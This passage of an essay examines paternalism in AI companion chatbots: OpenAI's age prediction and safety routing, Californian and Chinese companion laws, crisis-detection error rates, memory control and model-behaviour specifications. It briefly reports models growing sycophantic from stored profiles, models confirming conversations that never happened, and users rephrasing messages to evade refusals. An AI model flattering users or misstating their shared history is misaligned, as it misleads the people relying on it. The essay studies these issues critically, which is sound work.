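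Verification is a real remedy, but it requires users to show their face or identity documents to another company. OpenAI's help page also gives an email address for objections, but verification is the only way it lists to stop the age predictions. Some accounts don't have the option, partly because OpenAI already treats their users as adults, who don't need it.

Of the three classifications, age is still the easiest to defend, because it is a matter of record. Ana has authority over her feelings, intentions and identity, but not over her date of birth. A wrong estimate of her age may insult her by implying that she lied, but it doesn't decide a question that was hers to settle. She can also correct it with a passport, whereas she has no similar way to prove that she isn't distressed.

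OpenAI also presents age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults". It has only partly kept that promise. In October 2025 the company announced mature content for adults who had verified their age, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026 (Lee, Bo and colleagues, *Large Language Lovers*, 2026).

### Sending emotional messages to another model

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at greater length before it answers. The company would do this whichever model the user had chosen, because it had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

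Subscribers soon noticed the routing. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn it off and that it wasn't clear when ChatGPT had switched models. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides" and wrote that adults deserve to choose the model that fits their tolerance for risk. Nield compared the routing to watching television with the parental controls locked when there are no children in the house.

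Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, answered in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models temporarily and for one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was broader than the acute distress OpenAI had first mentioned.

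For someone like Ana, a search for acute distress would require the system to judge her state of mind. The wider trigger, based on emotional topics, requires less judgement about her but applies to many more of her messages. It would apply to her June message about leaving medical school, however calm she was. If she then wrote that she was fine and wanted her usual companion back, it might apply to that message too.

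Turley explained the purpose of the routing but offered users no way to refuse it. Telling people which model is active when they ask also does little for those who don't know the model can change. Soft paternalism could justify briefly checking whether someone is in trouble, but it is harder to see how it could justify a change of model that continues whatever they reply.

In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress and began routing such conversations to it instead. In February 2026 it retired that model from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o, the older model that many of the complaints were about. The notes run to August 2026 and don't mention the routing ending or changing form, so its status in late 2026 is unclear.

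Detection has clearly continued. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI's safety documentation for a later model, says the company has strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs across long conversations. Responding to those signs within the same model could spare users a sudden change in the chatbot's personality. It would also make the judgement harder to notice, because a user can ask which model is replying but may never suspect that the same model has started treating her as someone at risk.

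### What California and China require

California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. LegiScan's *Bill Text* sets out two main duties for operators. They must give clear notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. They must also maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

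Operators have to publish the protocol and, according to GovBuddy's summary of the bill, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to such statements. People can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Further duties apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, in the law's wording as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Whether an estimate like ChatGPT's counts as knowledge is open to argument. The wording may also give companies that would prefer not to know a user's age a reason not to check it.

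China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, go much further. They cover services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and education. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists what a provider must do as the signs become more serious:

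- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind her that the content is AI-generated, and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- If she shows extreme emotions, it must produce calming content and encourage her to seek help.
- If it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact.

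Users must name that contact when they register. Latham & Watkins' list of emergencies includes major property loss as well as suicide. If the rule covers a competent adult who is about to put her savings into a risky business, her family would learn of a decision that is hers to make.

The draft would have required more interpretation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in February that providers would have to analyse users' states of mind and assess their emotions and level of dependence while protecting privacy. Latham & Watkins' account of the final text lists duties triggered by signs of dependence but no general duty to assess it. The practical difference may be small, because a provider can't respond to signs that it doesn't look for. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, also describes the final rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

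The fines are modest, with a maximum of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also suspend a service, which large companies probably fear more.

Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California and attributes their differences to different views of the user. The American laws let users decide what the relationship is like and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within these relationships and tries to protect them more broadly. This account describes the adult provisions fairly well, although California also requires extra care for minors, and the Chinese rules also protect user choice. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep them talking.

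### How much each duty asks the provider to interpret

The duties to disclose, to respond to suicidal statements and to assess dependence require very different amounts of interpretation.

| Duty | What the provider has to decide | How Ana could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the companion is an AI | Whether a reasonable person would take it for a human | She doesn't need to, because the notice makes no claim about her |
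| Respond to suicidal statements | Whether her words express suicidal thoughts | She can explain what she meant, though a denial doesn't prove that she is safe |
| Assess dependence | Whether the companion has too large a place in her life | She can barely do so, because nobody has fixed how much is too much and people may expect a dependent user to deny it |

A duty to disclose treats everybody alike, but it may achieve little. The women who built their own companions in Feng and colleagues' study knew exactly what they were talking to, and that knowledge hardly changed how they felt.

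A duty to respond to suicidal statements starts from something the user wrote, but the system still has to interpret it. "This exam is killing me" is normally a complaint about an exam, and a songwriter may type far darker lines without being distressed. California's law requires only a referral, so a misreading has small consequences. A songwriter who gets a helpline number in reply to a lyric can ignore it and keep writing.

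Dependence is much harder to establish. Suppose Ana writes to her companion for three hours every evening. She might be withdrawing from her friends, or she might be comparing music courses before a deadline. Her hours of use would be the same either way, and the software can't detect whether she is still in touch with her friends. This is why clinicians diagnosing an addiction ask about the rest of a person's life.

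*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang [董 and 汪], 2026) argues that the Chinese rules use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people, and proposes that the law also consider users' mental condition. This would direct protection better if providers could judge mental condition reliably. If they can't, it would give them a reason to collect more intimate information and draw more doubtful conclusions from it. A reminder after two hours of use is cruder, but it requires only a timer, and the user can see why it has appeared without anyone having to judge her mental condition.

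### When most of the people flagged are fine

A companion that doubts students' decisions will mostly be wrong if few of them would change their minds, and a detector of crises has the same problem. Suppose that 1 in 100 users is in crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everybody else. Among 10,000 users:

- 100 are in crisis, and it flags 90 of them;
- 9,900 are not in crisis, and it flags 495 of them;
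- it therefore flags 585 people, of whom 90, or about 15%, are in crisis.

If *r* is the share of users in crisis, *s* the share of those whom the detector catches and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is in crisis is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15

The result depends heavily on *r*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the same invented detector would be right about fewer than 3% of the people it flagged. The estimate itself relies on detection and misses people who say nothing explicit. OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations. The post doesn't give the error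 rates of its own detector, so outsiders can't calculate this figure for ChatGPT.

A 15% chance that the user is in crisis is enough to justify offering help. The companion could write, "That sounded very dark. Was it about you? If it was, here is a number you can ring at any hour." For every person in crisis who saw this, five or six others would see it without needing it. They would lose a few seconds and perhaps feel a little misunderstood, which is a minor harm compared with failing to reach somebody who may be about to die.

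A forced change has to help more than the offer does, not just more than doing nothing. Suppose 60 of the 90 people in crisis would accept an offer of help. Forcing a change on everyone flagged could then add a benefit only for the other 30. It would also affect the 495 who were never in crisis, more than 16 for each person it might help, and they couldn't decline it. Even those 30 might not benefit, since some might stop confiding in the companion.

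Because a death can't be undone, irritating 16 users to save one life may be justified when the measure is as slight as using a more cautious model for a single message, provided that model actually helps. This justification weakens as the measure becomes more severe. Locking Ana out of her account or telling her sister that she is suicidal could do serious harm if the sentence was a lyric, and a 15% chance of being right doesn't justify either. OpenAI set a limit of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most*, which said that the company was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

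An offer also produces better evidence. A second check with the same error rates as the first, but independent mistakes, would again flag 81 of the 90 people in crisis and about 25 of the 495 others, so roughly 77% of those flagged twice would be in crisis. Independence is a generous assumption, because a second program reading the same lyric would probably make the same mistake. Ana's answer to a direct question, or a trained person's reading of the whole conversation, would add new information.

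### An alert that the user has agreed to

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them first. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm has come up and encouraging them to check in, without any details of the chat.

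Ana could therefore nominate her sister in January to receive alerts, and a system that sent one in June would be acting on Ana's own decision. It would alert her sister only about self-harm, not about Ana's plans to leave medical school.

The Chinese rules give an emergency contact a similar role but make having one compulsory. This works better for people who would never name a contact themselves, who may well include some of the most isolated. OpenAI lets users choose whether to name a contact and remove that person at any time, even in a crisis. That makes its arrangement weaker than a self-binding directive, but OpenAI admits that its reviewers, who see only a conversation, may misjudge the situation.

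Experts also disagree about these conversations. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies about mental health were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A system trained to match their judgement would have the same uncertainty.

### How users experience a provider's changes

Lee and her colleagues give the closest view of how users experience protective changes. Between October and December 2025 they analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in romantic relationships with AI. They also interviewed 13 people with AI companions, most of whom used general chatbots, and ran a survey. They discarded all but 43 of the 502 survey responses as spam or poor quality.

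Participants tended to see the safety rules, which they called guardrails, as something a company did to their companion. One said that the company "refus[ed] to let him speak", and another called the companion "lobotomized". Some thought the rules existed to protect companies from liability. Several said they had been using the relationship to steady themselves, and one complained that the changes took away their ability to "self-manage". Six of the 13 interviewees mentioned past trauma. A measure meant for vulnerable people can evidently remove something they rely on, though the study can't show whether they would be better off without it.

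People also learned to phrase messages to avoid refusals, kept documents describing their companion's character, and moved the companion to another provider's model when the rules became too tight. Users who know that expressing sadness will make their companion sound like a stranger may stop expressing it, which would hide distress in the people the system most needs to identify. The study shows people avoiding the rules but doesn't show people in crisis doing so, though that seems a reasonable worry.

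Although others objected, one respondent was pleased that her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Across the forum, the average positivity of posts had been rising slightly before the release and declined afterwards. The change was gradual, at about 0.0003 points a day, and safety routing began only weeks after the new model, so the figures can't separate their effects.

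A larger study of 54,861 Reddit posts, covered by the Harvard Gazette and described in Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, supports the same conclusion. Around major changes to each product, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities. The Replika change was a protective restriction on erotic roleplay, which the company introduced in February 2023 after regulators raised concerns about minors. Adults wrote that their companion was gone or had become "like someone else". Replika later let some long-standing users return to an earlier version.

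These figures are second-hand and describe people who chose to post, and happy users have less reason to post. They do show that such changes distress some users, and providers should take that into account. But the changes may still have been right, since people can grieve for something that was bad for them.

A change can hurt a user without being paternalistic towards her in particular. When OpenAI retires a model, it does so for everybody and makes no judgement about Ana, whereas routing responds to what she has just written. She may miss her old companion equally in both cases, but only routing rests on a judgement that she needs different treatment at that moment. Users losing a retired model mainly need notice and a chance to prepare, and Landes reports that researchers at the University of Surrey recommend consulting users and helping them cope. Users who are routed also need a way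 to challenge the judgement.

### Minors

Stronger protection is easier to justify for children. Their judgement is still developing, and adults already make many decisions for them that would be outrageous if made for Ana. A child may also find it harder to resist software designed to hold her attention. A flag is also more likely to be correct, because minors are probably far more common than people in crisis. If one account in ten belonged to a minor, a detector with the error rates used above would be correct for about two thirds of the accounts it flagged.

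But the other third would be adults. Protecting minors this way means estimating everyone's age, and some adults will have to submit a selfie to get the adult version back. That seems tolerable if the correction is quick and the teen version remains useful in the meantime. It would be much less tolerable if the system also sent reports to the parents of an adult it had mistaken for a minor.

Rule-makers differ over what to forbid. China bans virtual partners and family members for all minors, and requires a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other human-like services. OpenAI's model should not call itself a teenager's friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The European Commission has proposed an EU KIDS Act. According to Zarkos's *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (2026), Article 14 of the act would address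 behaviour likely to create emotional dependency and, with some exceptions, would by default restrict the reuse of what a minor said in earlier conversations.

Zarkos supports protection but warns that it becomes paternalistic when adults treat every form of trust or closeness as evidence of harm. He would target designs that exploit trust or make it hard to leave, and let young people help decide on the safeguards. The evidence partly supports his caution. When he looked for direct studies of minors, nine sources met his strict criteria, and none was a long-term study that could show that chatbots cause harm. Chatbots may still be harmful, and few parents would want to wait ten years for better evidence. But the lack of evidence is a good reason to test whether the safeguards themselves work.

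Minors also vary widely in age. A ban on virtual boyfriends makes obvious sense for a nine-year-old, but a seventeen-year-old is months away from being free to have one and may have thought about it more carefully than many adults. She also has some claim to privacy. Under the Chinese rules, parents can view summaries of how a minor uses the service. OpenAI's parental controls don't let parents read conversations, but the company alerts them in a limited range of high-risk situations, including signs of acute distress and, since August, of eating disorders. OpenAI's approach is probably the better balance for most families. An alert can still make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from the parent who receives it, and the software may be unable to detect this unless she has mentioned it.

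## Dividing authority between user, system and provider

An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can see that classification, but she can correct it only indirectly, and she can't stop the software from acting on it in the meantime.

A user model involves the powers to write an entry about a person, see it, correct it and act on it. Suppose a companion's software records that Ana doubts herself under pressure, and the companion acts on this entry by softening its replies about exams. If her provider added a page listing every entry, Ana could see this one but still not change it. A delete button would let her remove it, but the software may already have used it in a summary of her character, which the deletion would not change.

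### Three ways to share the powers

| Power | The user decides | The system proposes and the user confirms | The provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an entry | Ana writes it herself | The software drafts it and stores it only if she agrees | The software stores whatever the provider's rules select |
| See it | She sees everything | She sees each draft and everything she has accepted | She sees what the provider chooses to show |
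| Correct it | She edits or deletes it | She rejects or rewords it, and can reopen it later | She asks, and the provider rules on her request |
| Act on it | The companion does only what she has asked | The companion suggests a step and waits | The companion follows the provider's rules |

Letting the user decide everything gives her a lot of work, though it looks the most respectful. Ana would have to write down her January request and remember to delete it in June, and few people would keep a file about themselves up to date. The software also couldn't store a pattern she had missed, such as that she wrote about quitting before each of three exams.

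The system can catch such patterns by proposing entries, which Ana can still refuse, but much depends on how and when it asks. Suppose that at one in the morning, after a bad evening's revision, she sees a box that reads "Ana doubts herself under pressure. Save?" Tapping yes is easier than working out what is wrong with the sentence, so even an entry she confirms needs a label showing that the software proposed the wording.

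Some provider authority is hard to avoid, even though leaving everything to the provider sounds like the worst option. The provider has to choose the defaults before Ana opens the app, and protective duties can require it to respond to signs of danger that she would rather it ignored.

A companion could use different arrangements for different entries. Ana could have sole control of "future doctor" and confirm or reject goals the companion proposes, while the provider decides what happens if she writes that she sees no reason to wake up tomorrow. She would need to know which arrangement applied to each entry, or she might mistake a rule she can't change for a preference she once set.

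### When only one side remembers

By June, Ana has forgotten most of what she typed in January, while the software can search all of it. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) define this asymmetry as a relationship in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history far better than the other, and can choose which parts to bring up. Friends both forget, and Dorri and Zwick argue that this helps people forgive each other and change. On their account, the imbalance exists even if the provider never exploits it, because someone who knows that the software keeps everything may start to censor herself.

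The paper gives the example of a financial assistant reminding a customer that she regretted her impulsive purchases last January. The reminder may be useful, but it also puts the assistant in charge of recounting their shared past. Ana's companion would have the same advantage if it told her, "In January you said medicine was all you wanted," because she would have no record of her own to check.

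Dorri and Zwick seem to overrate the software's accuracy, which they count among its advantages, and they describe AI memory as tending towards literal preservation. But many companions store a model's paraphrase, and in tests, models have confirmed conversations that never took place. The record can therefore be given more authority than Ana's memory without being more reliable.

They propose organising memory around the user's own goals. The software would ask whether to keep a particular episode, group what it keeps by life projects such as "career change", and check from time to time whether the goals still hold. If it had asked Ana on a quiet afternoon in May whether she still wanted to be held to finishing medical school, it might not have had to infer the answer from a late message in June. Ana should name the projects herself, because filing her rehearsals under "hobbies" or "career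 change" is an interpretation, and the heading may affect what the software retrieves.

Dorri and Zwick also want memory to be visible, interpretable and open to challenge. Visibility and challenge correspond to the powers to see and to correct. Interpretability means the user can find out why an entry came up in a particular reply, as in "I'm suggesting a break because you wrote about quitting before your last three exams." Without such explanations, Ana could read two hundred entries and still not know which ones influenced the reply.

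The paper also proposes giving older entries less weight, letting users declare an amnesty for a period of their lives, and keeping what people say in one area of life out of others. It predicts that a moderate amount of memory helps people and that years of it across every part of life does harm. It also expects users to find it harder to leave as the record grows, since a new system would start without it. The paper is conceptual and contains no data, so these predictions are hypotheses, as is its claim that more control over memory would reduce the harm.

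### What OpenAI tells its models

The companies that build language models publish rules about how far a model should interpret its users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines. OpenAI has updated the document twice since. Its summaries of the changes describe new principles for teenagers, guidance on false premises and on the limits of what a model can do, and smaller edits.

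Several of the October rules would apply to Ana's companion if it ran on one of these models. The model should look for the intention behind her words, using her history if available. It may politely object to a request that seems to go against her interests, but should respect her final decision. It must not pursue goals that she hasn't stated and that don't follow from her instructions. In OpenAI's example, a user is in a difficult situation with a peer. The model can suggest how to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. The same rule would forbid an unrequested email to Ana's sister.

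For longer tasks, OpenAI requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Every scope must expire, and precommitments need the same safeguard. The model may not go beyond the scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. This rule comes close to banning paternalistic action, though it does less to limit paternalistic talk.

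A later instruction also replaces an earlier, contradictory one of the same rank. If what Ana said in January and what she said in June both count as her instructions, the June instruction applies.

### When history changes behaviour without an instruction

Guidelines, the lowest level, can give way to contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and style can shift in response to such cues, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks. If Ana has joked with her companion for months, it can joke about July without being told to, but it shouldn't start agreeing with her more because she seems to enjoy it.

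The distinction is sensible, but models don't reliably keep to it. Jain and colleagues found that stored profiles made several models more agreeable, though nobody had asked for that, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Tone can also convey an interpretation of the user. If a companion gradually starts speaking gently and anxiously to Ana, it is treating her as fragile without making a claim she could deny.

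OpenAI also points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The Spec therefore mostly governs the power to act. Whether Ana can see or correct a memory entry depends on how the company built the rest of the product.

One rule about companionship has top-level authority, so users can't waive it. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone regards the assistant as a companion. Ana couldn't override this by asking the model to be her only confidant. The rule is partly paternalistic, because it restricts her for her own good. But it withholds only one kind of conversation, it applies to everyone, and anyone can read it, which makes it much easier to defend than steering users covertly.

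### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to consider what a user immediately wants, as well as her deeper goals and unstated standards. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new arguments, and someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about the others but may not want Claude to fix them. Claude should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

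Anthropic also says Claude should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives and give weight to their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", two aims that can conflict. For Ana, that would probably mean voicing a concern about July and then helping her. For harder cases, Anthropic appeals to widely shared ideas of what makes someone a good presence in another person's life rather than giving a formula. By those ideas, flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive, and moralising is disrespectful.

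Anthropic's test for reliance is more specific, accepting forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who wants code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support too. This test brings back the problem with idealised preferences, since somebody has to guess what Ana would endorse. The guess does little harm if it only leads the companion to ask after her bandmates. It would matter more if the companion decided she was too dependent and became colder as a result.

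Anthropic concedes that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to check. One of its arguments against relying on rules is that a model trained to always recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help, might learn to protect itself in general at the expense of the person it is talking to. This worry is plausible, but Ana can point to a written rule when the companion breaks it.

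Under both documents, if a separate business runs Ana's companion, its instructions normally rank above hers, within limits set by the model's maker. Both companies also accept that she may be unable to see those instructions. She could therefore see all of her user model and still not know that the provider had told the companion to discourage talk of leaving.

### A rule for asking

Both companies want models to ask when a request is unclear, but not all the time. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything. A simple rule from decision theory balances the two concerns. If *p* is the chance that the companion has misread Ana, *L* is the cost of acting on a misreading and *c* is the cost of asking, it should ask when

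*p* × *L* > *c*

Say the chance of error is 10% and asking costs 1, in whatever unit measures trouble to Ana.

- If an error would cost 20, acting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than 1, so the companion should ask.
- If an error would cost 5, acting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is less than 1, so it should act.

The break-even point is an error that does 10 units of harm. Giving Ana practice questions she didn't want does much less harm than that, but cancelling the wrong one of two Friday appointments might do more.

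The rule assumes that asking removes the error, but a tired or bored user may approve the wrong thing. If a chance *q* of error remains after she has answered, asking is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*. With *q* at 6% and a loss of 20 from the error, the left side is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which is too low to justify the question. Needless questions that tire or bore her can therefore make useful ones not worth asking. Under the formula, the companion should now act without asking, although waiting until breakfast and asking then might be better than acting or asking now.

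### What the rule leaves out

The companion has to estimate *p* itself. A well-calibrated system that reports a 10% chance of error is wrong in about 10% of such cases. If the real chance is 10% and the companion puts it at 2%, it calculates the expected harm of an error rated at 20 as 0.4 instead of 2, and acts when it should have asked. Changes in the user's goals are especially hard to handle, because a system that hasn't noticed the change has no reason to raise its estimate. The provider could use measured error rates for each kind of decision rather than the model's confidence at the time.

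The rule also treats all questions as equally harmless. "When would you like to leave?" and "Are you sure you want to throw all that work away?" each take Ana the same few seconds to answer, but the second pressures her to stay.

More importantly, the rule counts only the loss from being wrong. Suppose the companion is 99.9% sure that Ana wants to withdraw from university, and that a mistake would mean a loss of 500. The expected loss from acting is 0.5, so under the rule it should send the form without asking. The companion would then have made a decision that belonged to Ana, even though it was almost certainly right about what she wanted.

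One could add a penalty, *W*, for deciding on someone's behalf, which applies even when the guess is correct, so that the companion would ask when *p* × *L* + *W* > *c*. But if *W* is larger than *c*, the companion always asks, and *p* and *L* make no difference. For decisions such as leaving university, it is simpler to list the things that the companion may never do without asking, and to use the rule only for smaller matters such as the calendar.

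In Mihale-Wilson's field study, 305 participants considered AI assistance in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, including some that they didn't perceive as reducing their autonomy. Perhaps they felt that the assistant should have asked, or didn't trust it to get things right. Either way, a provider can't establish that users are content with an assistant's independence just by asking whether they still feel in control. Writers on nudging often count gentle steering as soft paternalism, so participants may have accepted more than checks on whether a choice is informed. Everyday scenarios may also be a poor guide to what people would accept from a companion they had confided in for months.

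### Questions instead of nudges

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that questioning should be the main purpose of such systems, not just a safeguard.

1. Modern life presents people with more decisions than they can think through, so those who refuse AI help may become unable to act effectively.
2. If the help takes the form of nudges, somebody else's view of a good choice shapes what they do.
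3. AI can apply the same view to a vast number of choices, which also weakens the process by which people try different things and learn from the results.
4. A question can change someone's mind and leave the new opinion her own, wherever the question came from.
5. So AI systems should help people by raising questions, much as a philosophy tutor does.

Defenders of nudging such as Sunstein reply that some framing is unavoidable, because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus answers that people would make many choices the same way however the options were worded, and that a frame nobody designed isn't a policy. His second answer doesn't help a companion's provider much, because the provider did design the frame.

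The aim of the questioning is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He gives the example of a hurried diner who usually orders fish and vegetables, but sees a banner for the most popular dish nearby and picks that for fear of missing out. His judgement fails the test because, on reflection, popularity wouldn't have mattered to him. Ana's companion could test her decision by asking whether she would still leave if the exams had gone well, and whether she would still choose music if it never paid the rent. She would have better grounds for confidence if her decision survived these questions, and if it didn't, she would have changed her own mind.

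Koralus concedes that a system can manipulate its user by asking questions. He adds that the system must seek the truth and aim to help the user reach a view that she can sustain. Both conditions are difficult to check from inside a conversation. He also finds it acceptable for a tutor's opinion to influence which questions come up, because the student remains free to answer differently. But a companion that asked Ana ten questions about musicians' incomes and none about night shifts in hospitals would have favoured one answer without stating a view. Koralus admits that nobody can finally settle which range of questions is appropriate.

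He also mentions research suggesting that the evidence that nudges work disappears after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. If that is right, ordinary nudges are less dangerous than his argument requires, though nudges that a companion tailors to one person might work better. He proposes such a system but reports no test of it. One advantage of his proposal is that it doesn't demand endless reflection. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't consider whether a better table exists elsewhere, and Ana should likewise be able to say she has thought about it enough.

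### Making it costly to contradict the user

Kim's framework for affective sovereignty designs the system's objective to favor the user's own account of their feelings. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim traces the idea to a job candidate whom a system scored low on enthusiasm in a video interview. She said that she had been nervous and that restraint shows respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

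An ordinary emotion classifier learns to minimise its prediction errors. Kim's risk function has three parts, which one can write in outline as

*R* = *R*(prediction) + *R*(override) + *R*(manipulation)

The prediction term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The override term adds a penalty when the system contradicts what the person says she feels. The manipulation term penalises coercive or deceptive influence on her emotions. The total is often lowest when the system makes no claim and asks her instead, especially when it is uncertain.

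A procedure called DRIFT applies this while the system is running. Before the system acts on an emotional reading, a series of gates checks how uncertain the reading is, whether the action complies with the user's preferences and the rules of the setting, and whether the action looks coercive. If a gate stops the reading, the user sees it and can confirm, correct or decline it. A machine-readable "contract" holds the user's preferences, including which emotions the system may ask about and how often it may interrupt. Ana could use the contract to forbid questions about sadness after midnight.

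Three metrics make the system's behaviour open to audit:

- the Interpretive Override Score is how often it contradicts the user's own report;
- the After-correction Misalignment Rate is how often it repeats a mistake that she has corrected;
- Affective Divergence is the gap over time between what it estimates she feels and what she reports.

In a simulation with ten random seeds, the safeguards reduced overrides from 32.4% to 14.1% and repeated errors from 36.4% to 13.2%. The system deferred about 70% of decisions to the user. Kim had planned a study with 48 people but had not yet carried it out, so no human trial supports these figures.

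The fall in overrides from 32.4% to 14.1% is also hard to interpret, because Kim doesn't say what the percentages are shares of. If both are shares of all decisions, deferring 70% of decisions at random would have cut overrides to about 0.3 × 32.4 = 9.7%, which is better than the gates achieved. If 14.1% is a share of only the decisions the system still made itself, the gates did pick out the risky ones. Both readings assume that the original system deferred nothing.

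Kim sees the high rate of deferral as a form of respect. A companion that asked Ana to check seven out of ten readings of her mood would be exhausting, and she might soon approve them without looking. For most messages, though, the companion can defer without asking, by answering what she wrote and making no claim about how she feels.

Even a large penalty for contradicting a user doesn't give her a right not to be contradicted, because a system that is confident enough may contradict her anyway. The gate for her stated preferences gives firmer protection. The override and divergence metrics can also miss gradual persuasion. If the companion slowly persuades Ana that she is sad, her reports will move towards its estimates, and both overrides and divergence will fall. Only the manipulation term could detect this, and slow persuasion in a friendly voice may be very hard to detect.

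### Correcting an inference under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see their personal data and to have a company correct any inaccuracies. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it can include a companion's conclusions about Ana as well as her own statements. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script, and the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data covers opinions and assessments, including the examiner's comments.

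The right to correct an inference is weaker than the right to see it. The court explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't use the right to improve his answers after the exam, but an examiner's comment might be inaccurate if it failed to record what the examiner had concluded. A provider could similarly argue that "doubts herself under pressure" accurately records its software's inference. Ana could reply that the companion uses the line to describe her, so its accuracy should depend on whether it fits her. Her reply seems stronger, but she would have to show that the description was wrong, which is far harder than showing that she had left medical school.

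The GDPR offers her two smaller remedies. She can add a supplementary statement to incomplete data, such as a note that she disputes the line, and she can require the provider to restrict its use of contested data while it checks their accuracy, with some exceptions. Depending on the legal grounds for keeping the entry, she may also be able to object to its use or have it erased. None of these remedies gives users a general right to overrule inferences about themselves. A provider could still grant that right by letting users delete any inferred record without disproving it.

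### Whether the emotion rules reach text

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. This means data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as her face or voice. What a person writes isn't biometric data in this sense. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, therefore exclude the analysis of a text's emotional content from the ban on emotion recognition, but include inferences from the way someone types.

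The ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, so it doesn't apply to a companion that infers from the wording of Ana's June message that she is upset. If she had spoken the message and the companion had analysed her voice, it would count as an emotion recognition system and face other duties under the Act, but the ban still wouldn't apply to an app she had chosen to use at home. It might apply if her medical school supplied the companion to its students. Even then, the ban wouldn't cover detecting tiredness in her voice, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

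The Act therefore sets stricter rules for a companion that has detected a shake in Ana's voice once than for one that has read her messages every night since January, although the second has probably inferred more intimate things about her.
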